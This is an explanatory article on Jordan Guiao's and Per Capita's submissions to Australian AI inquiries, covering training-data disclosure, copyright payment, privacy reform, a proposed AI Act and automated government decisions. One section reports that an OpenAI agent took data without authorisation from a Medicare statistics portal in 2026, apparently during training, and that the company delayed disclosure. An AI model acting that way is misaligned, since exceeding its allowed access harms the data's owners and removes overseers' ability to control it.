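# Jordan Guiao and the Centre for Responsible Technology's submissions to Australian AI inquiries

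## Guiao, his two institutes and the inquiries

Jordan Guiao is an Australian technology policy researcher who has pressed the federal government since 2023 to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), first at the Australia Institute and then at Per Capita, both think tanks. He usually does this through submissions, which are written statements that any person or organisation may send to a government department or parliamentary committee considering a policy. His arguments concern the material AI models learn from, the lack of binding AI law in Australia, and the country's reliance on a handful of foreign technology companies. Hundreds of others wrote to the same inquiries, including OpenAI, Google, unions, universities and private citizens, so it is hard to tell what any one submission achieved.

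Guiao came to policy from broadcasting. According to his staff biography, The Australia Institute's *Jordan Guiao*, he was head of social media for both national public broadcasters, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the Special Broadcasting Service (SBS), and he lived and worked in Silicon Valley for a time in 2018 and 2019. Monash University Publishing's *Jordan Guiao* instead describes him as a digital strategist at the ABC and head of social media only at SBS. A festival speaker's profile, SXSW Sydney's *Jordan Guiao*, adds the commercial channel Network Ten. He was a research fellow at the Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Technology, then its director, before he moved to Per Capita. Crikey's *Jordan Guiao* gives the full title of his book about online extremism as *Disconnect: Why we get pushed to extremes online and how to stop it*. He also edited the collection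 *The Public Square Project* with Peter Lewis, his colleague at both think tanks.

### From the Australia Institute to Per Capita

The Australia Institute launched the Centre for Responsible Technology on 20 November 2019, according to its *The People vs Tech*. Lewis, a director of the communications firm Essential Media, led the centre. He argued at the time, in the institute's *Australia Institute Launches New Responsible Tech Initiative*, that academics, officials and some businesses were already doing good work on digital disruption but lacked a common place to share it that was free of the companies profiting from the disruption.

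Four years later, Guiao and Lewis were running a different centre at a different think tank. No announcement gives the date Guiao moved. SXSW Sydney still listed him as director of the Centre for Responsible Technology for a session on Wednesday 18 October, a weekday that matches 2023. On 12 December 2023, he and Lewis signed the launch notice for Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square* (2023), Lewis as convenor and Guiao as responsible technology director. The move therefore became public in the roughly eight weeks between those dates. It appears to have been amicable, since they end the notice by thanking the Australia Institute for supporting their earlier work.

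The older centre closed when they left or soon after. The Australia Institute now marks it "Defunct" on its page, *Centre for Responsible Technology*, which still lists Guiao's 2023 submission on AI first under latest research.

The new centre had a wider purpose than AI. *The Centre of the Public Square*, an undated Per Capita description, gives its focus as building better places for public discussion, starting from criticism of the big platforms. The launch notice listed three aims: policy advocacy, pilot projects in civic engagement, and a long-term plan for a self-sustaining community of citizens. The centre's first project brought together participants in the national disability insurance scheme, their families and academics.

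The Australia Institute made the July 2023 submission on AI, but Guiao gave his 2024 evidence to the Senate for Per Capita. *Submissions and additional information*, Parliament of Australia's full list for the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, has Per Capita's Centre of the Public Square at number 20, with a supplementary submission at 20.1. The Australia Institute is not named in any of the 245 entries. Nine entries withhold the submitter's name and one is confidential, so the institute could have made a hidden submission, but a think tank that publishes its advocacy would have little reason to do so.

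Guiao and Lewis also appeared in person at the committee's Sydney hearing on 21 May 2024. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked the centre a question about identifying AI content and regulation, which it answered in writing. The reply, which the committee received on 6 June, was the earliest of the 59 sets of written answers listed.

### The documents

Guiao is credited as the author of the 2023 submission, *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability*, written on behalf of the Centre for Responsible Technology. Authorship of the later work is less clear. *Responsible Technology*, the think tank Per Capita's list of its output in this field, has ten items from April 2024 to September 2025, with no individual credited for any of them. The table lists the documents most directly relevant to AI. Its exact dates come from Per Capita's list, except for the date of the hearing.

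| Date | Document | Addressed to | Named author |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability* | Federal industry department, consultation on safe and responsible AI | Jordan Guiao, for the Centre for Responsible Technology |
| 8 May 2024 | *A Public Australian AI* | No addressee listed | Per Capita only |
| Hearing on 21 May 2024 | Submission 20, supplementary submission 20.1 and oral evidence | Senate committee | Centre of the Public Square; Guiao and Lewis as witnesses |
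| 9 October 2024 | Submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Federal industry department | Per Capita only |
| 11 October 2024 | Submission on the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill | Parliament | Per Capita only |
| 4 February 2025 | Submission on automated decision-making by government | Attorney-General's Department | Per Capita only |
| 26 September 2025 | Submission on data and digital technology | Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body | Per Capita only |

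The Senate evidence of May 2024 can be confidently attributed to Guiao because the committee recorded him as a witness, with the title Director of Responsible Technology. He probably contributed to the October 2024 submissions, which fall within that job. For 2025, it is safer to credit Per Capita rather than Guiao.

Per Capita's list of the centre's work also includes submissions on doxxing (maliciously publishing someone's private details), online safety, social media and the market power of digital platforms, as well as an August 2025 report, *Checking for MistAIkes*, which disputes popular claims about AI and productivity. Several of these deal with the same companies as the AI submissions.

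### How the inquiries worked

A government department usually starts a consultation by publishing a discussion paper and inviting replies. After officials read the replies, ministers announce what they intend to do, sometimes in stages. In the 2023 consultation, the industry department received 510 submissions and published 447.

A Senate inquiry begins when the Senate passes a resolution that creates a committee, sets its questions and gives it a deadline. The committee calls for submissions, chooses some of the submitters as witnesses, and questions them in public. A witness who cannot answer on the spot may take a question "on notice" and reply in writing. The committee then publishes a report with recommendations, and senators who disagree or want to go further can attach their own comments. The government tables a response in Parliament but does not have to accept the recommendations.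 A submitter therefore has to persuade the senators, who then have to persuade ministers.

The federal government's work on AI began in June 2023, when the industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, to ask where existing law fell short. Guiao's first submission responded to that paper. In an interim response in January 2024, the government conceded that existing law did not adequately address the risks of AI. It said it would consider mandatory duties for high-risk uses, meaning those likely enough to cause serious harm to need special rules, while leaving low-risk uses largely alone. A temporary expert group advised the government on those duties until mid-2024.

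By then the Senate had opened its own inquiry. It created the committee on 26 March 2024, as the committee recounts in the opening chapter of its final report, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background*. The terms of reference ran from bias and error in AI systems to threats to democracy, the growth of a responsible Australian AI industry, and the technology's environmental cost. The committee held six days of hearings. It was due to report by 19 September 2024, but the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the inquiry could take in the United States election. An interim report on AI and elections came out in October 2024. (The committee's own chapter misdates it to October 2023, five months before the committee existed.)

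In September 2024, while the inquiry was still running, the industry department published its proposals for mandatory guardrails, a set of ten legal duties for people who build or use high-risk AI. Guiao and Lewis had given Per Capita's evidence to the senators in May, four months earlier, so their testimony could not address the proposals. The centre had a chance to respond in its October submission. The senators took the proposals as their starting point. The Senate committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in November, made 13 recommendations, the first of which endorsed one of the department's options for a new law.

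The government released a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. It tabled its formal response to the Senate on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report (Australian Government, 2026). The response relies heavily on the plan.

### Two measures of influence

How far a recommendation got and whether Guiao had anything to do with it are separate matters, and they need separate evidence.

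Each recommendation gets one of four verdicts on its outcome. It counts as adopted if the government has put it into law or firmly committed to it, and as partly adopted if the government has done some of it or made it voluntary. It counts as deferred while ministers are still consulting or reviewing, and as refused if they have ruled it out or acted contrary to it.

Applying these labels takes some judgement, because the Australian Government did not accept or reject the committee's 13 recommendations one at a time. It grouped them under seven themes and described its policies on each theme. Seven of the recommendations share a single part on safety and regulation, and some appear under more than one theme. The government often gave no plain yes or no, so the labels have to be based on what it has done or promised.

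Official citations are the most direct evidence of whether anyone in government or Parliament took notice of Guiao. The Australian Government does not name him or either of his institutes in its response. It doesn't quote any of the other submissions either, so the omission is only weak evidence that he was overlooked.

The Senate committee cites Guiao, Lewis or Per Capita at least three times in its final report:

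- In the chapter on industry, Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the committee credits the Centre of the Public Square with a warning about a few foreign companies coming to dominate AI. The footnote names Guiao and points to his evidence at the Sydney hearing.
- In the chapter on work, it reports Lewis's view that schemes modelled on occupational health and safety could help workplaces manage the risks of AI.
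- In the same chapter, it quotes submission 20 on retraining workers whose jobs AI displaces.

The committee cites neither Guiao nor Per Capita in its chapter on regulation, which contains its three recommendations for an AI law, or in its account of the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work. Guiao had put training data first in his July 2023 submission, but he sent it to the industry department and not to the senators, so his absence from the copyright discussion is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems.

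A citation is modest evidence of influence, because it shows that someone working on the report found the material usable but not that it changed a senator's mind. Two of the three citations appear close to a recommendation, but in both cases others had made similar arguments to Per Capita's. Guiao's warning led into a call for sovereign AI capability, the ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, and the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended more government support for that broad goal. A footnote in the report lists seven other submissions as examples of the many that urged it, including those of the consulting firms Deloitte and Accenture. Lewis's remark precedes a recommendation to extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI in the workplace. The committee attributes much the same idea to eight other participants, among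 them the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Human Rights Law Centre and two technology vendors. One of the eight, Elizabeth O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch, co-hosts a podcast on technology politics with Lewis.

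## Training data: disclosure, privacy and payment to creators

Three of the five recommendations Guiao made in July 2023 concern training data, which is the text, images and other material an AI model learns from. He wanted the government to make developers disclose which datasets they use and where they get them, to strengthen privacy law and name AI in it, and to ensure that copyright holders and other data owners are paid.

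The arguments for disclosure, privacy and payment to creators share a premise that companies cannot build AI models without enormous datasets, so a model is only as legitimate as the way its developer gathered the data. Guiao said developers were training on four kinds of questionable material: public posts whose writers did not know about it, writing whose authors had not agreed, data that people had given a company for another purpose, and information that people assume is private, such as health and financial records. Outsiders could not check how much of each had gone into a model, because developers did not disclose their datasets. Disclosure would show whether a company had asked for consent and whether it had taken personal information, but privacy and copyright law would still be needed to get people paid or data deleted.

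### The three recommendations

The disclosure duty would fall on the owners of AI models and AI products, among whom Guiao named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. He did not say how detailed the disclosure should be. He reported that OpenAI had used BookCorpus, a repository of unpublished book manuscripts. Under his wording, a developer could easily comply by naming BookCorpus without listing any of the manuscripts in it, but authors would need the titles to know whether their work had been used.

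Guiao asked the government to bring AI explicitly within the Privacy Act 1988, which was then under review, and to apply the principles of consent, data minimisation and purpose limitation to it. Under these principles, people must agree to the use of their data, and a company may use only as much data as its product needs to work and only for the purpose for which it collected them. To illustrate purpose limitation, Guiao said that most people who open a Gmail account would not foresee that Google might train AI on their messages.

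The example explains the principle well, but he gave no evidence that Google had trained its models on private email. The news article he cited on Google's changed terms has a headline about data scraped from the web. Minimisation is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people can use in many ways its developer did not choose. The data a loan-scoring tool needs is fairly clear, but a general-purpose model usually improves with more data, so its developer could argue that everything it collected was necessary. That argument is weaker against purpose limitation, which depends on what people were told and not on how useful their data turned out to be.

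Guiao welcomed the early licensing deals between AI companies and publishers, such as OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press, but thought this voluntary approach too haphazard. He wanted a mandate that would bind every owner of a large AI system. His list of people to pay included authors, artists, musicians, journalists and programmers, as well as the "owners of any data". That last group goes well beyond copyright, which protects the expression in a work and so gives no claim to someone whose shopping history ends up in a dataset. He called for an investigation into what companies had scraped, on what terms and with what effect on creators. He did not propose a rate or say who would collect the money.

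### A public broker

He partly filled that gap in May 2024 with Per Capita's *A Public, Australian AI*. The paper's last page names Guiao as its author, although Per Capita's publications list does not. It proposed a Public AI Commission that would arrange compensation or "enterprise agreements" between AI companies and the holders of data. These arrangements would cover news, creative works and statistical data about the whole population, and developers would also owe compensation for Australian works they had already used. The commission would also check that AI practices were safe and in the community's interest.

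Per Capita left it unclear who would keep the money. In the proposal's heading, the commission would charge AI companies for Australian datasets, and the paper's conclusion suggests that these charges could help fund publicly owned AI. In the text between them, the commission would obtain compensation for copyright owners. Both could be true if creators were paid for their works and the state was paid for its statistics, but the paper does not make that division. It also gives the commission no power to set a price when negotiations fail, so a developer that disliked the terms could decline to sign.

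### How it would work for a novelist

An Australian novelist would not be unusual in having a book in a pirated collection that a developer used for training. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the copyright chapter of the Senate committee's report, Meta faces lawsuits in the United States over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian.

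Under Guiao's scheme, the developer would first disclose that it had trained on the collection and say where the collection came from. The novelist, her publisher or an authors' society would then check whether it included her book. The commission would bring the developer and the authors' side together to agree on a sum, probably for thousands of books at once, which the developer would pay. The novelist would receive her part of the authors' share through her publisher or society.

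A novelist would first have to prove that the developer used her book. When senators asked Meta whether it trained on copyrighted material without permission or payment, the company replied that documenting individual items was infeasible at that scale, and that it could not know for certain whether a given piece of public data was under copyright. Amazon said that it does not disclose specific sources. Meta's answer has some force against a demand for a complete list of titles and their copyright status, since a web crawl takes in billions of pages whose ownership nobody has recorded. It has much less force against a demand to name the collections, because a company that downloads a library of pirated books can record that it did so. Meta's objection applies less to Guiao's loosely worded request than it would to a stricter one, but under his request the novelist would have to do the searching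 herself.

Then someone has to decide what her book is worth. Removing one novel from a training set would barely change the model, so a single novel has almost no bargaining value, but removing all novels might do real damage. Authors therefore have a good reason to bargain as a group, which is probably the best argument for the commission. Group bargaining does not make the individual payments large, though. If, for illustration, a developer paid $50 million a year for five million Australian works and divided it equally, each work would earn $10 a year. Paying more for longer or better-selling books would help some authors at the expense of others, and the commission would have to defend the formula.

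The hardest problem is that copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. If the developer copied the novel in the United States, its defence would rest on American law, even though Australians use the resulting model. Parliament could avoid this by attaching the duties to the sale of AI products in Australia, wherever the training took place. Guiao's disclosure rule would suit that approach because it covers product owners as well as model owners, though he did not explicitly propose it.

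### The case for an exception

Technology companies, by contrast, wanted copyright law relaxed. Google called for Australia to do this in April 2023 so that AI could mine websites, according to a Guardian article that Per Capita cites. Such requests are usually for a text and data mining exception, which would let developers use software to copy large amounts of material and analyse it for patterns without asking its owners.

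Google's Lucinda Longcroft told the senators that training AI models only on works out of copyright would lower the quality of their answers. Copyright in most countries lasts at least 70 years after an author's death or a work's publication, so the training data would include little about modern events or subjects such as LGBTQI rights. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services applied the same reasoning to Australia, warning that restrictive law could keep local culture out of AI systems.

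Some of the support came from outside the industry. The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which speaks for public education, told the senators that American developers could rely on a flexible "fair use" defence, and that the lack of one in Australia impeded the development and use of AI there. The Australian Libraries and Archives Copyright Coalition also favoured more flexible access to data and digital content, partly to help Australian research, in its *Submission in response to Productivity Commission Harnessing data and digital technology*, although it was concerned about what AI would cost libraries.

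These points amount to a serious objection to Guiao's approach. Strict Australian law encourages developers to train their models elsewhere, so Australia may end up with neither the investment nor the payments. Meanwhile, a local start-up that cannot move bears the full cost of compliance. Even a willing developer also cannot negotiate with everyone who has posted text online.

The Productivity Commission took up the issue in August 2025 in an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It asked whether Australia should introduce a copyright exception for text and data mining, and on what conditions, but made no recommendation, according to the Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* slightly overstates this by calling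 it a proposal. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) said in its reply that the commission had raised a "fair dealing" exception. Australian law already has several of these, for purposes such as research, criticism and parody, and each requires the use to be fair. The Australian Copyright Council had told the senators that courts would probably not consider scraping fair when it produced something that competed with the original works. A developer relying on the new exception could lose for the same reason, so the exception might have given Google less than it wanted.

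### The creators' reply

Creators' organisations saw no need for a copyright exception. The Copyright Agency, which licenses published works on behalf of their owners, argued in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that Australia could develop AI and host data centres without one. It added that an exception would harm AI as well as the creative industries, because AI depends on a continuing supply of good new material. It had earlier told the senators that developers could already license a vast range of content. It also pointed out that Britain had declined to widen its own exception, that Japan was considering narrowing one, and that more than 24 copyright cases against AI developers were under way in the United States. Both the agency, which earns its income from licensing, and Google, which would save money under an exception, have a financial interest in the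 outcome.

Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in September with copyright law unchanged, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The deal supports the Copyright Agency's position on hosting, but Anthropic is expected to run its Claude models there, not train them, unless the law changes. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, reportedly said that OpenAI was not ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, head of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," and said that his members also wanted training to happen in Australia under licence.

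Ormston's offer suits music well because one organisation can license a large share of the repertoire. It is less useful for the web pages and forum posts that make up much of a training set, because their writers don't belong to a collecting society.

### What the senators recommended

The Senate committee sided firmly with the creators. It called the companies' argument about cultural representation "farcical", and it noted that Google had cited the protection of intellectual property as a reason for not disclosing its own training data. Three of its recommendations followed:

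- **Recommendation 8:** keep consulting creators through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which the Attorney-General's Department had set up in December 2023, about what the committee called the "unprecedented theft" of their work.
- **Recommendation 9:** require developers to be transparent about the copyrighted works in their training data, and ensure that they license those works and pay for them.
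- **Recommendation 10:** consult urgently on how to pay creators for commercial AI outputs that draw on their work.

Recommendation 9 combines Guiao's first and third requests, but its disclosure duty covers only copyrighted works, not personal information. Guiao sought payment for training but did not mention a share in what a model later produces. Recommendation 10 adds that share, an idea that came from the screen guilds.

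The likeness to Guiao's requests is weak evidence of his influence, because the Parliament of Australia attributes the calls for transparency and payment to the recording industry, the journalists' and performers' union and the guilds. The committee probably had his copyright argument too. It quotes a passage on retraining from submission 20 that matches *A Public, Australian AI* word for word, and in that paper the complaint about unpaid copyright work comes directly after the passage. The committee seems to have preferred to cite the people whose work was at stake.

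### From a firm refusal to the leaked options

On 26 October 2025, the government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said this gave certainty to Australian creators, a statement the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later quoted to the Prime Minister. The decision favoured Guiao's position, as he had complained in May 2024 that technology companies were lobbying to weaken copyright. It kept the existing law but added no means of enforcing it.

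The Australian Government (2026) answered recommendations 8 to 10 together in Part 5 of its response to the Senate. It repeated that it was not considering an exception and listed three priorities on which it had consulted the reference group: licensing arrangements, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. This in effect accepts recommendation 8. The government did not commit to making developers disclose their training data, and it set out no plan for payments on AI outputs. It wrote that other copyright issues "may be the subject of future Government consultations".

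The Attorney-General's Department had circulated a discussion paper on copyright and AI transparency. According to *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), by the law firm Allens, the creative, broadcasting and technology organisations that replied through the reference group in October 2024 generally preferred transparency rules for the whole economy. That preference tied disclosure to a general AI law, but by 2026 the government was relying mainly on existing legislation. Guiao's first recommendation is best described as deferred, with no sign of a date.

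The debate over payment resumed in mid-2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centre investment in return for a copyright carve-out, and that the governing Labor Party was divided. The companies also proposed a fund for creatives, which met resistance, according to So's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic reportedly wanted a simple system for making overall deals with owners, according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026). On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, appeared to settle the matter when he said in a speech that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", as reported in AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright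 laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026).

Two months later, on 15 September, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age describes two options. In one, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights holders could also train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected. In the other, companies would make agreements with collecting societies that also covered non-members in the same creative field. Under both, creators would have to "digitally protect" their work to opt out.

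The second option is the closest government policy comes to what Guiao proposed. It would replace millions of separate negotiations with a few collective ones, and companies that might otherwise pay nothing would pay creators. But existing collecting societies would do the bargaining instead of a public commission, and creators who said nothing would be treated as having given permission, whereas Guiao had objected to companies using work without its creators' consent. The novelist would be paid without having to sue, but she would have to restrict access to her book to keep it out of training data, and she could do nothing about pirated copies already in circulation.

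The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. Rights holders abroad agreed. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories argued in a letter to Albanese on 19 October that opt-outs had not worked in Europe and that the change would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. Those aims conflict whenever a creator wants more than a company will pay or does not want to sell at all.

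On 28 October, UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) announced a proposal called Copyright Plus, which aimed to improve creators' position without trying to reverse the spread of AI. On 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition wrote that the government had released no legislative text. The coalition understood that ministers were considering collective licences, quotas of licensing deals and a statutory licence, under which the law itself permits a use in return for payment. Later that month, APRA was still gathering signatures against a carve-out through its "Not theirs to take" campaign, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). Payment to creators therefore remains deferred at the end of 2026. Ministers now seem more willing to require some payment than they were in 2023, but they may do it by weakening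 creators' right to refuse the use of their work.

### Privacy reform

Privacy law has changed more than copyright law, though little of the change concerns training data. The government introduced a bill with a first set of privacy amendments in 2024. In Per Capita's October submission on the bill, *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment* (2024), the centre welcomed a new right to sue over serious breaches of privacy, a children's online privacy code, stronger powers for the Information Commissioner, more openness about automated decisions, and criminal offences for doxxing. Per Capita recommended some changes but urged Parliament to pass the bill during that term as a first step towards broader reform.

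Others took much the same view. In its *Inquiry into the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 provisions*, the OAIC, the privacy regulator, also called the bill a first step and welcomed the government's promise of a second set of reforms. Digital Rights Watch said in its *Submission* (2024) that the bill lacked an updated definition of personal information, an end to exemptions such as the one for small businesses, and a "fair and reasonable" test.

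The fair and reasonable test is important to Guiao's Gmail example because a company can obtain consent of a sort by changing its terms of service and treating continued use as agreement. Under the test, its use of people's messages would have to be acceptable in the circumstances, even if they had technically agreed. This would probably protect users better than adding the words "artificial intelligence" to the Privacy Act, which the Australian Government already counts among the economy-wide laws that address AI risks.

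The amendments Parliament passed in 2024 included the right to sue, one of three reforms that Guiao singled out in *A Public, Australian AI*. They did not include the other two, data minimisation and limits on the use of data. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must also explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions. The government's 2026 response gives no date for the second set of reforms, but promises a "modernised and clear" Act that balances privacy protections against wider adoption of technologies such as AI. Guiao's privacy recommendation therefore counts as only partly adopted, mostly for its general call for stronger protection, because the rules he wanted for training data have not been introduced and may never be.

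## Binding law, a regulator and a halt to the most harmful uses

The last of Guiao's five recommendations in July 2023 dealt with the use of AI rather than its training. He wanted the government to list the most harmful uses in a risk register and then place a moratorium on them. By October 2024 Per Capita was asking for a more conventional measure, an AI Act with a commissioner to enforce it. Ministers had been moving towards such a law but dropped it in December 2025. Within a year, after an AI agent broke into a government health website, they were promising a narrower law.

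### The register and the moratorium

Guiao gave three examples of uses the register might list: widespread political manipulation with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), social scoring that discriminates against particular groups, and automated weapons and military systems. He discussed the idea in less than a page, and wanted "the Australian Government" to write the register but did not name a department or agency. He also did not say how severe or likely a harm would have to be for a use to be listed, whether anyone could challenge a listing, or when the moratorium would end.

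These gaps matter because the three examples would need different rules. A ban on political deepfakes would have to separate deception from satire, and Australia's implied constitutional freedom of political communication limits how widely Parliament could draw it. It would also do little about fakes made overseas. Parliament could more easily ban social scoring by federal agencies, but banks and insurers score people too, so the register would need to define which kinds of scoring it covered. Taken literally, the military example would cover warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. Guiao presumably meant weapons that select human targets without a person's approval.

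A moratorium is also poorly suited to some of these uses. It makes sense when a pause gives people time to fix something, such as an unreliable face-recognition system. Nobody would want to resume social scoring of minorities after a pause, so a permanent ban would be better. If the register comes first, as in Guiao's sequence, everything on it also stays legal while officials argue about the wording.

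The government has not created a register, but it has acted against particular abuses, mostly ones Guiao did not list. In August 2024 it amended the criminal law to make clear that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover AI-made images, and it later promised to restrict access to "nudify" apps. To address political deepfakes, it introduced a bill in 2024 that would have required a notice on digitally altered electoral material. In April 2026 it was still waiting for a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election before considering any changes to electoral law. A federal taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running of that election and probably did not affect trust in the result. That finding makes Guiao's first example look less urgent than it did in 2023, although a fake could still mislead voters in a smoothly run election.

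Any rule on deepfakes also works only if someone can recognise them. Per Capita's centre addressed this in its written answer to Senator Pocock, listed in the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*. Pocock later asked the Attorney-General's Department about banning deepfakes in elections, so the senators had at least taken up the problem. The moratorium is best counted as refused, because the government chose to rely on existing law and a few specific offences.

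### Extreme risk and AI-run cyber attacks

Guiao took a middle position on how dangerous AI might become. He noted that predictions ranged from the end of life on Earth to the end of scarcity, and called these extremes "little more than hype". But he thought some highly dangerous scenarios were very plausible, and warned against being naive about them. He said the extreme predictions had made it harder for governments to write useful policy, though he did not argue against those predictions in any detail.

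In all three of his examples, a person or a state chooses to do harm with AI. He did not mention cyber attacks, or AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The omission is understandable, because he offered the list only as a set of possibilities and few AI products in mid-2023 could do much without a person directing them. The omission is more noticeable now that Australia has had a real case.

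On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public-facing Medicare statistics portal, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and the delay. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). His answer suggests the breach happened during training.

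If so, Guiao's moratorium would not have prevented the breach. A register could easily include AI-run cyber attacks, but nobody seems to have directed this agent to attack anything, so there was no harmful application to halt. The useful rules would require developers to contain and test their models and to report failures quickly. The breach is also a small example of the loss of control that features in many of the predictions Guiao dismissed. It falls far short of the end of life on Earth, but it now seems too hasty to dismiss those predictions as "hype".

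### The objection to "responsible AI"

In Per Capita's May 2024 paper on public AI, Guiao returned to the question of who should answer for AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Australian government all used the term "responsible AI", then the usual name for good practice in the field. He objected that the phrase treats AI as an agent that can hold itself accountable and leaves unclear which of the many people behind a system should face consequences when something goes wrong. Those people include the engineers who build a model, their managers, the firms that license it, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it.

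The complaint about language is fairly weak. Most people who talk about responsible AI mean that companies should behave responsibly, and Guiao's job title was Director of Responsible Technology. His second objection is much stronger. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that an Australian start-up built on an American company's model, and the tool gives a seriously ill patient low priority. The hospital can blame the start-up, the start-up can blame the model, and the American company can point to terms of use that forbid medical decisions. All three may have published responsible AI principles. The patient needs a law that sets out which of them had to test the tool for this purpose, and what happens if they didn't.

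Guiao also suspected that companies were using voluntary principles to delay or avoid legislation, which he called "ethics washing". He described related tactics, such as lobbying for self-regulation and supporting only favourable rules. As evidence he cited a news report that large technology companies had urged the government to go slow on AI rules, and he contrasted Google's request for looser copyright law with its chief executive's public calls for regulation. These examples show that companies pursue their own interests, but not that a particular set of principles is empty. A company might sincerely follow its principles while opposing a badly drafted law.

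### An AI Act with a commissioner

In September 2024, the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails that partly assigned responsibility. They would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and give affected people a way to challenge outcomes, among other duties. The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law and amending existing laws to apply it, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy.

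In Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the centre chose the third route and made four recommendations:

- an AI Commissioner with powers across the whole economy, under a new Australian AI Act
- a list of the specific activities that count as high-risk
- similar lists of medium-risk and low-risk activities, which would also set out how to deal with related issues such as privacy and misinformation
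- a clear position on how the law, and liability under it, would apply to AI products already on the market

A single commissioner would help in cases like the hospital's, where a complaint might otherwise pass between the privacy, consumer and medical device regulators. But AI is now part of so many products that the commissioner's role would overlap with those of nearly every regulator in the country. Those regulators know more about their own fields, and the law would have to specify who takes the lead.

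The lists are the most debatable part. Per Capita wanted them to make businesses' obligations clear, and a list does give more certainty than a general test. But lists go out of date, and companies can exploit gaps in an exhaustive one. If the high-risk list named credit and employment decisions but not rental applications, a company could sell landlords an AI tool for rejecting tenants without meeting any of the duties. Lists for medium and low risk make this worse unless the Act has a default category for unlisted activities, which Per Capita did not propose. The same chatbot might also be used for activities with different levels of risk, such as summarising a meeting and advising someone on medication.

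The fourth recommendation raises a practical problem because companies update AI products constantly. A recruitment tool first sold in 2023 may have little in common with the version employers use three years later. The biggest existing products could escape a new law that covered only later releases, while a law that covered everything at once might make companies liable for design decisions they made before the rules existed. One compromise is to give older products a transition period and apply the full duties once the developer makes a major change. Per Capita asked the government to settle the matter but did not say how.

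The Senate committee reported the following month and agreed with Per Capita about the Act. It recommended dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk uses (recommendation 1), in line with the department's third option. It differed from Per Capita on how to define those uses, preferring general principles supplemented by a non-exhaustive list (recommendation 2). This approach would cover the tenant-screening tool if its effects were serious enough. It is a better design than Per Capita's, though it leaves businesses near the boundary somewhat less certain whether the law applies to them.

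Recommendation 3 would have put general-purpose models, including large language models, on the list. This fits poorly in a law about uses, since a model is not a use, and it would have imposed duties on a model's developer even if most customers used the model for low-risk tasks. However, it would have covered the company at the top of the supply chain, so the American developer in the hospital example would have had duties of its own. The law would also have been more likely to cover an OpenAI model that misbehaved in training than if it had listed only activities, though this would still depend on whether the duties began before release.

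### Automated decisions by government

Per Capita made a more detailed proposal in early 2025, when the Attorney-General's Department was consulting on automated decision-making by federal agencies. The consultation followed Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In its *Submission to the Consultation Paper on the Use of Automated Decision-Making*, the centre recommended that the rules distinguish AI from simple algorithms and treat AI as riskier, that people be able to understand how a system reached its result, and that core privacy principles apply. It also wanted agencies to publish what software they use, including its version and developer.

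Robodebt is a poor example for the first recommendation. The scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported, which anyone could do on paper. Under Per Capita's definition, this was a simple algorithm because it followed a programmer's fixed instructions. The harm came from applying an unlawful method to a very large number of people. A rule that regulated simple algorithms more lightly could therefore have made Robodebt look safer than an AI system that sorts agency mail. The decision's effect on the person is a better guide to risk than the kind of software used.

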